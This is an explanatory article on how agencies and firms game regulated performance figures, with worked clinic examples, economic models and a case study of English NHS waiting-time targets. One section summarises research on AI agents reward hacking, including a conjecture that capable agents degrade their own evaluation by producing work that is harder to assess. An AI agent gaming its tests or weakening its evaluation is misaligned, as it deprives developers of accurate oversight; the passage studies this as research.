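# Gaming of regulated performance figures by the agencies and firms that report them

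## What regulated metrics are and how a reported number can be moved

A regulated metric is a number that a law, regulator or binding policy uses to permit, pay, rank or punish. A public works agency may have to show that the benefits of a new river lock will exceed its costs. A hospital manager may lose her job over the share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours. Carmakers pay for carbon dioxide emissions above a limit, and banks must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish test scores and safety findings for their own products. In each case the organisation being judged supplies the number or its inputs, which are the assumptions and measurements used to calculate it.

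Gaming a metric means improving the reported number without a matching improvement in what the number stands for. Some writers use the word only for fraud. A report by Dr Foster, a British firm that analyses hospital data, limits it to the wilful manipulation of data, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, uses it more widely and includes "hitting the target and missing the point". The wider sense suits a comparison across countries and industries, since an act that breaks the law in one place may be routine in another.

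### Why decisions depend on numbers, and who supplies them

Bevan and Hood describe control by targets as having three parts. The controller states the desired result in advance and in measurable form, someone monitors performance against it, and consequences follow from the measurement. They regard such indirect control as necessary in any complex system. A minister, for example, cannot watch some 600 health care organisations at work. Managers often welcome a published target too, because the alternative may be conflicting, half-stated objectives under which they fail whatever they do.

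The organisation being judged usually already has the data. A clinic's receptionist logs arrivals, a carmaker owns the prototype, and a bank knows its borrowers. An outsider would have to pay to collect the same information again. For the largest transport projects, the traffic forecast alone may cost several hundred thousand euros (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013, *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*). So there is often no independent measure, meaning a measurement of the same outcome by someone with no stake in the result.

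### Tests before a decision and tests of results

A cost-effectiveness test lets a project or programme proceed only if its benefits, or its results per unit of money, exceed a set level. The most common measure is the benefit-cost ratio, which is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. A ratio above 1 is usually a pass. Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after the analyst reduces it by a yearly percentage called the discount rate.

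US law requires the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for household appliances at the highest level that is technologically feasible and "economically justified". The department must weigh several factors, including the savings in running costs over an appliance's life, which it has to forecast when it sets the standard.

The fuel economy law of the same period had a test of results, which a manufacturer passed if its new cars averaged at least 27.5 miles per gallon. Some tests of results are less clear-cut because they need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme or product. A meter can record how much electricity a house used last year, but not how much it would have used without a subsidy for insulation.

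Legislators also differ in how tightly they bind an agency to its own arithmetic. Bull and Ellig, in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, read thirty-three decisions of US federal appeals courts and sorted the underlying statutes into five types:

- Congress prescribes which option the agency must choose. The Toxic Substances Control Act once obliged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use "the least burdensome requirement" that gave adequate protection.
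- Congress lists the costs and benefits to weigh, as in the appliance law.
- Congress tells the agency to consider costs or benefits, or to be "reasonable", and gives no list. This was much the most common type in the sample.
- The rule must be technologically or economically feasible.
- Congress authorises regulation and is silent on costs and benefits.

A few statutes go further and forbid the agency to consider costs at all, though none of the thirty-three cases involved one.

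The wording of the law affects how much discretion an agency has. Both courts that applied a prescriptive law examined the agency's calculations in detail. Under the looser instruction to "consider" costs, scrutiny depended on the judges. Bull and Ellig compare rulings on uranium waste by the same appeals court, under nearly identical statutory wording. In 1985 the court recited one agency's conclusions and declared them reasonable, but in 1989 it worked through another agency's costs and benefits one by one. When the mandate is vague, the court may therefore not examine an agency's inputs at all.

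### How a number moves

A hypothetical clinic receives public money only if it sees at least 90 of every 100 patients within an hour. On an ordinary day 100 patients come. Eighty wait 40 minutes, ten wait 65 and ten wait 115, so the clinic scores 80 and fails. A threshold is the value at which the consequence of a metric changes. The clinic faces one at 90 patients, which determines whether it gets the money, and another at 60 minutes, which determines whether each patient in its log counts as seen on time.

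The clinic might first lobby for a different metric. Its average wait is (80 × 40 + 10 × 65 + 10 × 115) ÷ 100 = 50 minutes, so the same day's waits would pass a rule requiring an average below an hour. Health regulators face a similar choice with higher stakes. A safety rule that mostly saves old people looks better per death averted than per year of life gained. The Institute of Medicine's *Valuing Health for Regulatory Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006) advised US agencies to report four ratios together, which keeps an agency from reporting only the most flattering one. The ratios are cost per death averted, cost per life-year, and two versions of cost per quality-adjusted life-year, which weights each year by the health of the person living it.

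Even when the metric is fixed, a manager can move the reported number by changing its inputs. Suppose the clinic logs patients only when they reach the desk and adds an assumed 10 minutes for the queue at the door. The ten waits of 65 minutes then consist of 55 logged minutes and 10 assumed ones. If the manager cuts the assumption to 4 minutes, those waits are recorded as 59 minutes and the score rises to 90, even though the queue is as long as before.

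Inputs matter even more in a test done before a decision, because there is little else to base the result on. Say the clinic wants an extension that costs £1 million and will save patients' time worth £80,000 a year for twenty years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the savings have a present value of about £1.19 million, and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.19. At 7 per cent, they are worth about £848,000, and the ratio is 0.85. Economists have defended both rates in good faith, and the choice between them determines whether the extension passes. Bull and Ellig recount that when a court struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, it objected, among other things, that the agency had discounted the costs but not the benefits, and had compared the ban with no regulation instead of a milder rule. Both choices made the ban look better, but neither proves that anyone meant to mislead.

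The manager can also change which patients are counted. She decides that patients waiting for a blood test are not waiting for a doctor, and excludes the ten longest waits. That gives 80 out of 90, or 88.9 per cent, which still fails. She has to exclude twelve such patients for the clinic to pass, with 80 out of 88. Adding easy cases also works. If 100 people a day drop in to collect prescriptions and wait five minutes each, the clinic can include them and report 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent.

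Agencies and firms can also move a reported number by taking advantage of test dates or conditions. The ministry measures ten days a year and announces them in advance. On those days the manager cancels all leave, borrows two doctors and sees 94 patients in time. The ministry correctly records 94. If the figure is 80 on the other 240 working days, the true average for the year is (240 × 80 + 10 × 94) ÷ 250, or about 80.6. Test conditions for a car might be the temperature of the laboratory, while those for an AI model include the test harness, which is the software, tools, instructions and limits within which testers run it.

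Selective reporting means choosing which true results, periods, cases or attempts to publish. It requires many days to choose from, but no special effort on any of them. Suppose the clinic has an 80 per cent chance of seeing any given patient in time, independently of the others. By luck alone, it will see 90 or more in time on roughly one day in 175. Over 250 days, it has about a three-in-four chance of at least one such day, which it can then publicise.

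Last, the manager can falsify, which means reporting a value she knows is untrue. If she changes ten entries from 65 minutes to 59, the clinic scores 90.

Sometimes an organisation has an incentive to hold back, or to look worse now, because its future targets depend on its present results. This is called the ratchet effect. If the ministry bases next year's target on this year's result, a clinic that could reach 97 has reason to stop at 91. Bevan and Hood take the idea from studies of Soviet industry, where the economist Alec Nove observed that a wise director fulfilled 105 per cent of the plan, but never 125 per cent.

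### Falsification, discretion, error and improvement

A score of 90 may also reflect real improvement. If the clinic hires a nurse and the ten patients who waited 65 minutes now wait 55, the ministry's spreadsheet looks the same as it would if someone had altered ten entries. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists four situations that neither government nor the public can tell apart when an organisation reports that it has met its target. All may be well. The measured work may have improved while unmeasured work got unacceptably worse. Staff may have met the target in ways that defeat its purpose. Or they may have missed it and hidden the failure through ambiguous reporting or fabrication.

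Worse performance in unmeasured work, which Bevan and Hood call output distortion, is harder to classify than the others. If the clinic moves a doctor from follow-up visits, which have no target, to first visits, 90 first-time patients really are seen within the hour. That could be improvement or gaming, depending on whether the ministry wanted the number to represent prompt first visits or access to care.

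A figure is falsified only if it is untrue and the reporter knows it. If the reporter doesn't know, it is an honest error. For example, if a reception clock runs six minutes ahead of the one in the consulting room, a 65-minute wait is recorded as 59 minutes, the same figure a forger would write. Sincere optimism is also an error rather than falsification, even when it is convenient. A commentary on public works in Access Magazine (2016) described people who knowingly falsify figures as corrupt, but suggested that promoters who sincerely believe their own low cost and high passenger estimates are more common. That is plausible but hard to measure.

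Lawful discretion covers cases where the rules allow several values and the reporter picks one. The choice is gaming if the reporter made it for the sake of the result. This is rarely clear from a single choice, but inconsistent choices are stronger evidence. An office that discounts at 3 per cent for projects it likes and 7 per cent for projects it dislikes cannot justify both rates with one theory of discounting. Bull and Ellig report a mild case from 2011, when a court faulted the US Securities and Exchange Commission for assuming that shareholders would use a new right often when it estimated the benefits, and seldom when it estimated the costs.

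Honest errors can look one-sided among approved projects, because overly optimistic estimates are more likely to win approval. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2013), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, which first appeared in 2002, concluded from the systematic underestimation of building costs that error could not explain it and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this inference does not hold. Suppose twenty clinics propose extensions, each with a true benefit-cost ratio of 1.0. Honest analysts estimate ten at 1.2 and ten at 0.8. The ministry funds everything above 1.1, so every extension it builds disappoints, even though the twenty estimates were right on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that a stricter threshold makes the apparent bias larger. They accept that deception happens and say there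 is substantial evidence of it, but one-sided errors among approved projects can't establish it. Rejected projects can't be used for comparison, because nobody learns what they would have delivered.

### Evidence that can tell them apart

The most direct check is an independent measure, such as having each patient write their arrival and consultation times on a card. If the log gives 90 and the cards give 80, the new nurse can't explain the difference, but the fast clock or the forger still could. A small gap means little because patients misremember, but the gap between hospital figures and patient surveys in English emergency departments was sizeable.

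Bunching is an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold. If a 60-minute threshold had no effect, the number of patients recorded at each minute should fall smoothly, say from 46 in a month at 60 minutes to 44 at 61 and 42 at 62. A log with 110 at 60 minutes, 12 at 61 and 10 at 62 has 64 too many at 60 minutes and 64 too few across the next two. Bevan and Hood read a similar spike in ambulance response times as a strong sign that staff had reclassified late arrivals. But a nurse who watches the clock and hurries patients in at the fifty-ninth minute produces the same bulge, and those patients really were in time. Bunching shows that the threshold affects somebody's conduct, but it takes a second source to show whether staff moved patients faster or changed the recorded times.

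To establish whether an agency or firm knew its figure was wrong, investigators mostly need internal documents, such as emailed instructions to staff to alter entries or two versions of the same spreadsheet. Without them, it usually remains unclear whether the misreporting was deliberate. Auditors who examined English waiting lists found cases ranging from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate misstatement.

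A change of rules can help show whether a clinic has improved its service or only its reported figures. Suppose a ministry stops announcing the ten days on which it inspects a clinic, and the clinic's score falls from 94 to 80. If the clinic had earned its higher score by hiring a nurse, it would have kept most of the gain when inspectors came unannounced. Suppose the ministry also lowers the waiting limit from 60 minutes to 45. Within a month, the recorded waits that had clustered around 60 minutes cluster around 45, although the clinic has hired no staff and the queue is no shorter.

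## When gaming can be expected

Suppose the clinic gets a bonus of 10 if its score reaches 90. Hiring a nurse would raise the score to 90 honestly and cost 8, for a net gain of 2. Altering the log would cost 1, but with probability p an inspector catches the manager, and the clinic then loses the bonus and pays a penalty of 20. The expected net gain from altering the log is 10(1 − p) − 1 − 20p, or 9 − 30p, which is more than 2 when p is below 7/30, or about 0.23. A manager who cares only about the payoff would do better to hire the nurse if inspectors catch one forger in four, but to alter the log if they catch one in five.

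In this calculation, a larger bonus encourages gaming only among clinics that have no honest way to pass. For a clinic that can afford to improve, the break-even probability is the extra cost of improving honestly, divided by the sum of the bonus and the fine: (8 − 1) ÷ (10 + 20), or about 0.23. Doubling the bonus to 20 lowers it to about 0.18, because the clinic can earn the bonus honestly and now has more to lose. A clinic that can't reach 90 at any price can only alter the log or go without the bonus. Altering the log pays as long as p is below 0.3, and doubling the bonus raises that limit to about 0.48.

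Using lawful discretion is much more tempting than forging figures. If the manager picks a favourable assumption that the rules allow, the ministry can at most reject it and withhold the bonus. Without the fine, the adjustment is worth 9 − 10p, where p is the chance of rejection. This is more than hiring the nurse is worth unless p exceeds 0.7.

### Work that nobody measures

In the calculation, the clinic has only one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

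A small example in the form of their model shows that both sides can be right. A teacher spends t hours a week on tested basic skills and u hours on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The personal cost to her of a week's work, in money, is

C = ½t² + ½u² + ½tu − 6(t + u).

The last term is the satisfaction she gets from teaching. The term ½tu means that each hour on one skill makes an hour on the other more tiring. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus of a for each hour's worth of measured progress in basic skills. She chooses her hours to make at − C as large as possible, which requires

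t + ½u − 6 = a, and u + ½t − 6 = 0.

The solution is t = 4 + 4a/3 and u = 4 − 2a/3. Without a bonus, she spends four hours on each skill. With a bonus of 3, she spends eight hours on basic skills and two on higher-order thinking. A bonus of 6 raises her total hours from 8 to 12, as the supporters expected, but she spends all 12 on basic skills and none on higher-order thinking.

Each increase of 3 in the bonus adds four tested hours and removes two untested ones. If an untested hour is worth more than twice as much as a tested one, the school does better with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a builder who can shift attention freely between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and care and courtesy, which she can't. They proved that if the job is worthless to her without care and courtesy, the best contract is a fixed fee. They suggest this is one reason home improvement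 contracts seldom reward punctuality, but concede that frequent design changes could also explain it.

The effect reverses when the two kinds of work make each other easier. If the term ½tu had a minus sign, a bonus for basic skills would raise the hours spent on both. Predicting how a metric will affect unmeasured work therefore requires knowing whether that work competes with measured work for the same time and money.

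Adjusting the number can be included in the model as another task, one that raises the score but helps nobody. Holmstrom and Milgrom give manipulating accounting figures as an example. They add that an employer who expects manipulation should set the reward by weighing this waste against the real effort the reward induces. A weaker reward may therefore be worthwhile even if it also reduces real work.

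### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Many writers use the name Goodhart's law for all of this, though it comes from a narrower remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially those for the chosen measures. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood trace the law to British money-supply targets in the 1980s, which is too late. It came out of Britain's experience with the system of monetary control it adopted in 1971, which Goodhart (1984) described as troublesome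 in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of how the phrase spread, Goodhart called his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (2009), an article on audit in British universities that first appeared in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that later writers have read the original more broadly. Goodhart's remark was about a relationship between two numbers, which can fail even if everyone reports both numbers truthfully.

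The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the mid-1970s that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the harder people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that officers solve, illustrate both effects. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also inflate it by helping a burglar get an unjustly light sentence in exchange for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

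Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons helps separate the effect of a figure's consequences from the effect of the safeguards around it. Chicago officials guarded the vote count elaborately and the census hardly at all, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on votes, whereas politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

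### Why curing a threshold effect can worsen a ratchet

A single target affects good and bad performers differently. Suppose three clinics see 70, 88 and 97 of every 100 patients in time, and the ministry sets a target of 90 for all of them. The clinic at 88 has a strong incentive to raise its figure by two, by work or by gaming. The one at 97 can let seven more patients wait and still meet the target, and the one at 70 may not think it worth trying. Bevan and Hood call the tendency of results to cluster near the target a threshold effect. They point out that such a target can penalise an excellent organisation with a few failures and reward a mediocre one that stays just inside the limit.

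To stop the best clinic from coasting, the ministry could set each clinic's target at last year's score plus two, which gives targets of 72, 90 and 99. Suppose the weakest clinic could reach 80 this year. If it does, its next target will be 82, but if it stops at 72, its next target will be only 74. The best clinic also has a reason to hold back, since a score of 99 patients out of 100 would raise its next target to an impossible 101. Individual targets therefore reduce the threshold effect but create a ratchet. Returning to a single target would remove the ratchet, but the best clinic could then coast again.

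A ratchet, in which good results raise the next target, restrains only people who expect to be in the same job when that target takes effect. A manager about to retire loses nothing if her successor faces a harder target. People who report figures can also make the starting point look worse. Campbell repeated rumours that staff in American remedial teaching programmes kept scores low on the first test so that the second would show a larger gain.

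### Who reports and who checks

Not every manager who could profit from altering a log will do it. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of reporter:

- Saints volunteer their failures. In 2000 St George's, an English hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the operations itself.
- Honest triers neither advertise their failures nor disguise them. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its heart surgery on children.
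- Reactive gamers broadly share the controller's aims, but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity.
- Rational maniacs reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients.

Honest triers who see gamers collect the rewards may start gaming too. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The Bristol example also shows that honest triers can do terrible work.

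A clinic that reports meeting its target may have really succeeded, neglected unmeasured work, defeated the target's purpose or hidden a failure. A ministry can't tell which of these happened if it doesn't know how many of its clinics belong to each type.

The ministry's own conduct affects the chance of detection. In the opening calculation, p is the probability that an inspector finds an adjustment and acts on it. If she finds half of all adjustments and acts on every one, p is 0.5 and the clinic should hire the nurse. If she acts on only two in five of them, p falls to 0.2 and altering the log pays again.

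Those in authority may prefer not to know about gaming. A minister who has promised shorter waits benefits from figures that show them, whether or not the figures are true. *Goodhart's law* lists this as one of the law's mechanisms, since authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it and may ignore manipulation. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, studied the British target system through documents and interviews with senior officials. He found that its central managers put few resources into checking data, took reported gains at face value and had no coherent strategy against gaming. This is consistent with that mechanism, but officials who were short of money, or who simply trusted the hospitals, would have behaved the same way.

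An outside auditor has a similar problem if the firm she audits chooses and pays her, because an unwelcome finding may cost her next year's fee. Researchers tested this in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Auditors can also depend too much on the government. Bevan and Hood judged that most of the bodies monitoring English public services had only limited independence, so they could add little credibility to the targets.

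Better checking can make reports less informative. *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State* (Chen, 2017) models US agencies that submit benefit-cost analyses to the White House office that reviews regulations. The agency knows the facts, and the office can discover them with effort. In the model, reports become less informative as the aims of the agency and the White House diverge. If the office reviews only some reports, they also become less informative as it gets better at uncovering what the agency knows. Both sides want a rule that suits the facts, so the agency has a reason to invite a review, and this limits how much it can credibly convey in its own report. In the model, reports can become vaguer in this way even if nobody falsifies anything.

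### Gaming a fixed test and degrading the test

The employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example cannot change the test. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, also consider an agent that can make the test less accurate. They study AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using software tools. Developers train these agents by scoring their output, and reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the developer wanted.

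Wang and Huang prove that an agent scored on a fixed test puts too little effort into the qualities the test omits, provided the score has some influence on its behaviour. In their model, the output has N qualities, the test covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among all N. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent pursues the score instead of the developer's real aims. The agent gives an untested quality only 1 − λ times the weight the developer gives it. A tested quality receives the same reduced weight plus λ times its weight in the score. If λ were zero, the agent would follow the developer's aims and the gaps in the test wouldn't matter. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this is Holmstrom and Milgrom's result in a new setting.

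They also prove that K/N shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They infer that the distortion also grows, but their first proof doesn't establish the link between coverage and distortion that this inference needs.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will degrade the test used to evaluate it by producing work that is harder to assess, without touching the evaluator's code. In their conjecture, an agent below some level of capability puts all its effort into the task, because real work still yields more. Above that level, the returns to real work have fallen so far that the agent puts some effort into weakening the test, and further gains in capability may leave the developer worse off. The argument assumes that tests do not cover more of an agent's work as it becomes more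 capable, and Wang and Huang have not verified one condition that a full proof would need. Organisations could similarly submit calculations too intricate for their supervisors to follow.

### Conditions that a case could contradict

The theory predicts gaming under the following conditions, and each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Something depends on the number.** The gap between the reported figure and an independent measure should widen once a reward or penalty is attached. A gap that was just as wide beforehand would count against this.
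2. **Real improvement costs much more than adjusting the number.** Organisations that can improve cheaply should game less than those that can't. If both inflate their figures equally under the same rule, cost is not the explanation.
3. **Detection is unlikely or the penalty is small.** Reported figures should move closer to the truth when checks become more frequent or fines rise. The prediction fails if the gap stays the same after reporters have had time to learn of the change.
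4. **Unmeasured work competes with measured work for time or money.** A stronger reward should then reduce the unmeasured work. Evidence that it held steady or improved would contradict this.
5. **The consequence changes abruptly at a threshold.** Results should bunch on the favourable side, and the bunching should move when the threshold does. A smooth distribution would contradict the prediction, as would a bulge that stays at the old value.
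6. **Future targets depend on present results.** Managers who expect to stay should hold back more than those about to leave. It would count against a ratchet if both groups regularly beat their targets by wide margins.
7. **The overseer benefits from good figures.** Such an overseer should check less and excuse more than one with nothing at stake. A ministry that exposes gaming behind its own published successes is a counterexample.
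8. **The audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor.** Its auditors should report better figures than independently paid auditors find at the same sites. If the two sets of figures agree, the source of the fee doesn't matter.
9. **Honest reporters see gamers rewarded.** Gaming should then spread over time. The prediction fails if honest reporters continue to disclose poor results for years while their rivals profit from gaming.

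## Waiting-time targets in English health care

The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats patients in Britain mostly free of charge. Long waits for planned operations had been a problem for some forty years when ministers in England introduced heavy penalties for them in 2000. In 2024 a later government promised shorter waits, with a first deadline in March 2026. The evidence on the earlier period is better, because auditors, patient surveys and a comparison with Scotland provide some independent checks on the official figures.

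### Star ratings, 2000 to 2005

From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly grade of zero to three stars for every NHS organisation in England. Each grade summarised performance against about 50 kinds of target, including a small set of "key targets". Managers of organisations with poor grades faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal, which is why Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror". Organisations with good grades got more freedom from supervision and the right to keep certain surpluses.

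One target limited how long patients could wait to be admitted to hospital for planned treatment. The government lowered the limit in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005.

Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

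The ambulance figures come closest to isolating the effect of the penalties. Since 1996 ambulance trusts, the bodies that run the service, had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The same target became a key one for the star ratings of 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent. Since the target had not changed, the new consequences probably explain much of the reported rise, though ambulances may not have arrived any sooner.

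### How ambulance services and hospitals met the targets

The Commission for Health Improvement, a health regulator, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them below eight minutes. In their logs, the number of responses spiked at eight minutes, whereas in an unaltered log it declines unevenly.

Trusts also had discretion over which calls counted. The eight-minute target applied only to calls that a trust classed as immediately life-threatening, which made up under 10 per cent of emergency calls in some trusts and over 50 per cent in others. Differences in the health of local people can hardly explain so wide a range, but honest disagreement about a vague definition might. The rules were also unclear about when the clock started. Two trusts that both reported 75 per cent could therefore be providing very different services, even if neither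 had misreported its figures.

In some places, patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that fell into the top category. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved their depots from the countryside to towns. Such a move does bring more patients within eight minutes, but it makes people in rural areas wait longer.

Patient surveys provide an independent measure of A&E waits. In 2004/05 hospitals reported seeing 96 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of the patients surveyed reported the same. Patients misremember, so the change over time is more informative than the gap in one year. The survey figure rose 8 points from 69 per cent in 2002/03, so patients noticed an improvement too. The official figure rose 19 points from about 77 per cent in 2002 (inferred from the 23 per cent who stayed longer). The periods don't match exactly, but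 the gap between the two measures seems to have more than doubled as the pressure on hospitals grew.

Falsified records would explain the wider gap, but so could patients' imprecise memories. One study of A&E waiting times found a peak at the four-hour limit. A patient who leaves after three hours and fifty-five minutes may well remember waiting four hours or more, and the target increased the number of such patients.

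Several tactics required no false entries. Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other seriously ill people. To meet another target, which required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

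Proof of deliberate misreporting was rarer. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done so for about three years or more, and five of the nine cases came to light only after outside pressure. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, followed up with spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists.

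The most serious documented harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not require falsifying its figures for new patients. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an undercount.

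Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of organisations, between 7 and 33 per cent in the studies they cite, had gamed their targets. The lower figure comes from the Audit Commission's spot checks and the higher from the ambulance study, so the range covers quite different kinds of gaming. Nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

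### England compared with Scotland

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) provides a way to estimate the genuine part of the improvement in waits for planned admissions. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when the UK government devolved responsibility for health. Scotland kept a 12-month limit on waits for several years, but it did not publish results for individual hospitals or penalise their managers. The change in Scottish waits can therefore be used to estimate how English waits would have changed without the English targets. Any further fall in England is an estimate of the targets' effect, provided nothing else that affects waits changed in only one of the two countries.

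Measured this way, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more. English hospitals also treated more patients for planned care, which they could not have done just by altering their waiting lists. Propper and colleagues found no apparent loss in emergency care and no decline in the quality of care, and some outcomes improved. They also found no evidence for critics' claim that hospitals were treating patients according to how close they were to the waiting limit instead of medical need.

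Propper and colleagues found that hospitals responded to the targets with some manipulation of their waiting lists, by suspending patients or removing them. A hospital could suspend a patient who was medically unready or could not come on the date offered, and the time she spent suspended did not count towards her wait. It could also remove her entirely, for example if she had been treated elsewhere. The researchers judged from their quality measures that patients' health had not suffered. However, the only other hospital work they examined was emergency admissions and length of stay, so they could have missed harm such as that from delayed eye appointments.

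These results are better than the theory of unmeasured work would predict. Propper and colleagues suggest that this may be because almost everybody agreed that waits were too long. They cite Friedman and Kelman's argument that a prominent target can become a mission that unites employees. The A&E evidence points the same way in part, since the National Audit Office found signs that patients became more satisfied as their time in the department fell. Real improvement and gaming can coexist, because a hospital that has treated more patients all year can still suspend a few awkward cases just before the count.

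### The 18-week measure

The main target now covers the wait from referral, usually by a family doctor, to the start of treatment under a hospital consultant. At least 92 per cent of patients on the waiting list should have been waiting no more than 18 weeks. The NHS has not met this standard since 2016. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to meet it again by 2029, with an interim target of 65 per cent for March 2026.

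The waiting list counts pathways, each of which is one referral, so a patient with two conditions may appear twice. NHS England, which runs the service and publishes the figures, estimated that there were about 85 people for every 100 pathways in June 2026 (NHS England, 2026).

Politicians and newspapers often describe the 65 per cent as the share of patients treated within 18 weeks. In fact it is the share of people *still waiting* whose wait so far is under 18 weeks. That makes it sensitive to who leaves the list as well as to how many do. Take a hospital with 1,000 patients on its list, 620 of them within 18 weeks:

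| What happens | Within 18 weeks | Whole list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 620 | 1,000 | 62.0% |
| The hospital treats 47 long waiters | 620 | 953 | 65.1% |
| The hospital removes 47 long waiters without treating them | 620 | 953 | 65.1% |
| 86 new patients join and nobody leaves | 706 | 1,086 | 65.0% |
| The hospital treats 47 patients who have waited under 18 weeks | 573 | 953 | 60.1% |

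A hospital can reach 65 per cent without treating anyone, and a surge of new referrals will raise its score to that level for a while even though the queue has grown. Treating patients who have not waited long lowers the score.

Removing people from a waiting list can be proper, because long lists accumulate duplicate entries and people who have recovered, moved abroad or paid for private treatment. Hospitals call the work of finding these entries validation. If all 47 long waiters in the example were errors of this kind, the true share was already 65 per cent, not 62, before they were removed. If they still needed treatment, the 65 per cent figure is misleading.

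### Payments for checking lists

In 2025 the government began to pay for validation. An annex to Andrew (2026), a letter to the statistics regulator from the opposition's health spokesman, collects ministers' answers on the subject. Providers received £33 for each "clock stop" (a recorded end to a wait) above an agreed baseline. NHS England paid out £32.535 million for validation between April 2025 and March 2026, enough for about 986,000 clock stops at £33 each. During a first "sprint" from April to June 2025, hospitals removed around 250,000 more pathways than in the same weeks of the previous year.

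The trade magazine HSJ reported concerns that the payments could be "wide open to gaming" when they were still a plan, as it recalled in *New research lays bare full impact of “unreported removals” on waiting list*. National guidance contains safeguards. A clinician must agree before a hospital returns a patient to the doctor who referred her, and both the patient and her own doctor should get a letter. But ministers gave Parliament no evidence of how often hospitals comply, and the department says it holds no central count of the pathways that validation removed.

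The King's Fund, a health charity, warned in its statement *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes* that hospitals may also strike people off waiting lists by honest mistake, for not answering messages that never reached them. It noted that 20 per cent of people reported receiving an invitation to an appointment after the date had passed.

### Unreported removals

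Since nobody publishes the number of validation removals, outsiders have turned to a different figure. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals*, an explanatory note, defines it as a residual:

unreported removals = opening list + new entries − completed cases − closing list.

Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 patients on its waiting list, adds 300 and reports 260 completed cases. The list should end the month at 1,040. If the hospital reports 1,000, it removed 40 patients without reporting the removals.

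Some of those 40 may have been treated in an earlier month, but their paperwork missed the deadline, the thirteenth working day after the month ends. The hospital then takes them off the list but doesn't count them as completed in any month unless it later revises its figures. Others may have missed their first appointment, been listed twice, or been referred to a hospital that doesn't perform the procedure. The residual also includes any error in counting new entries.

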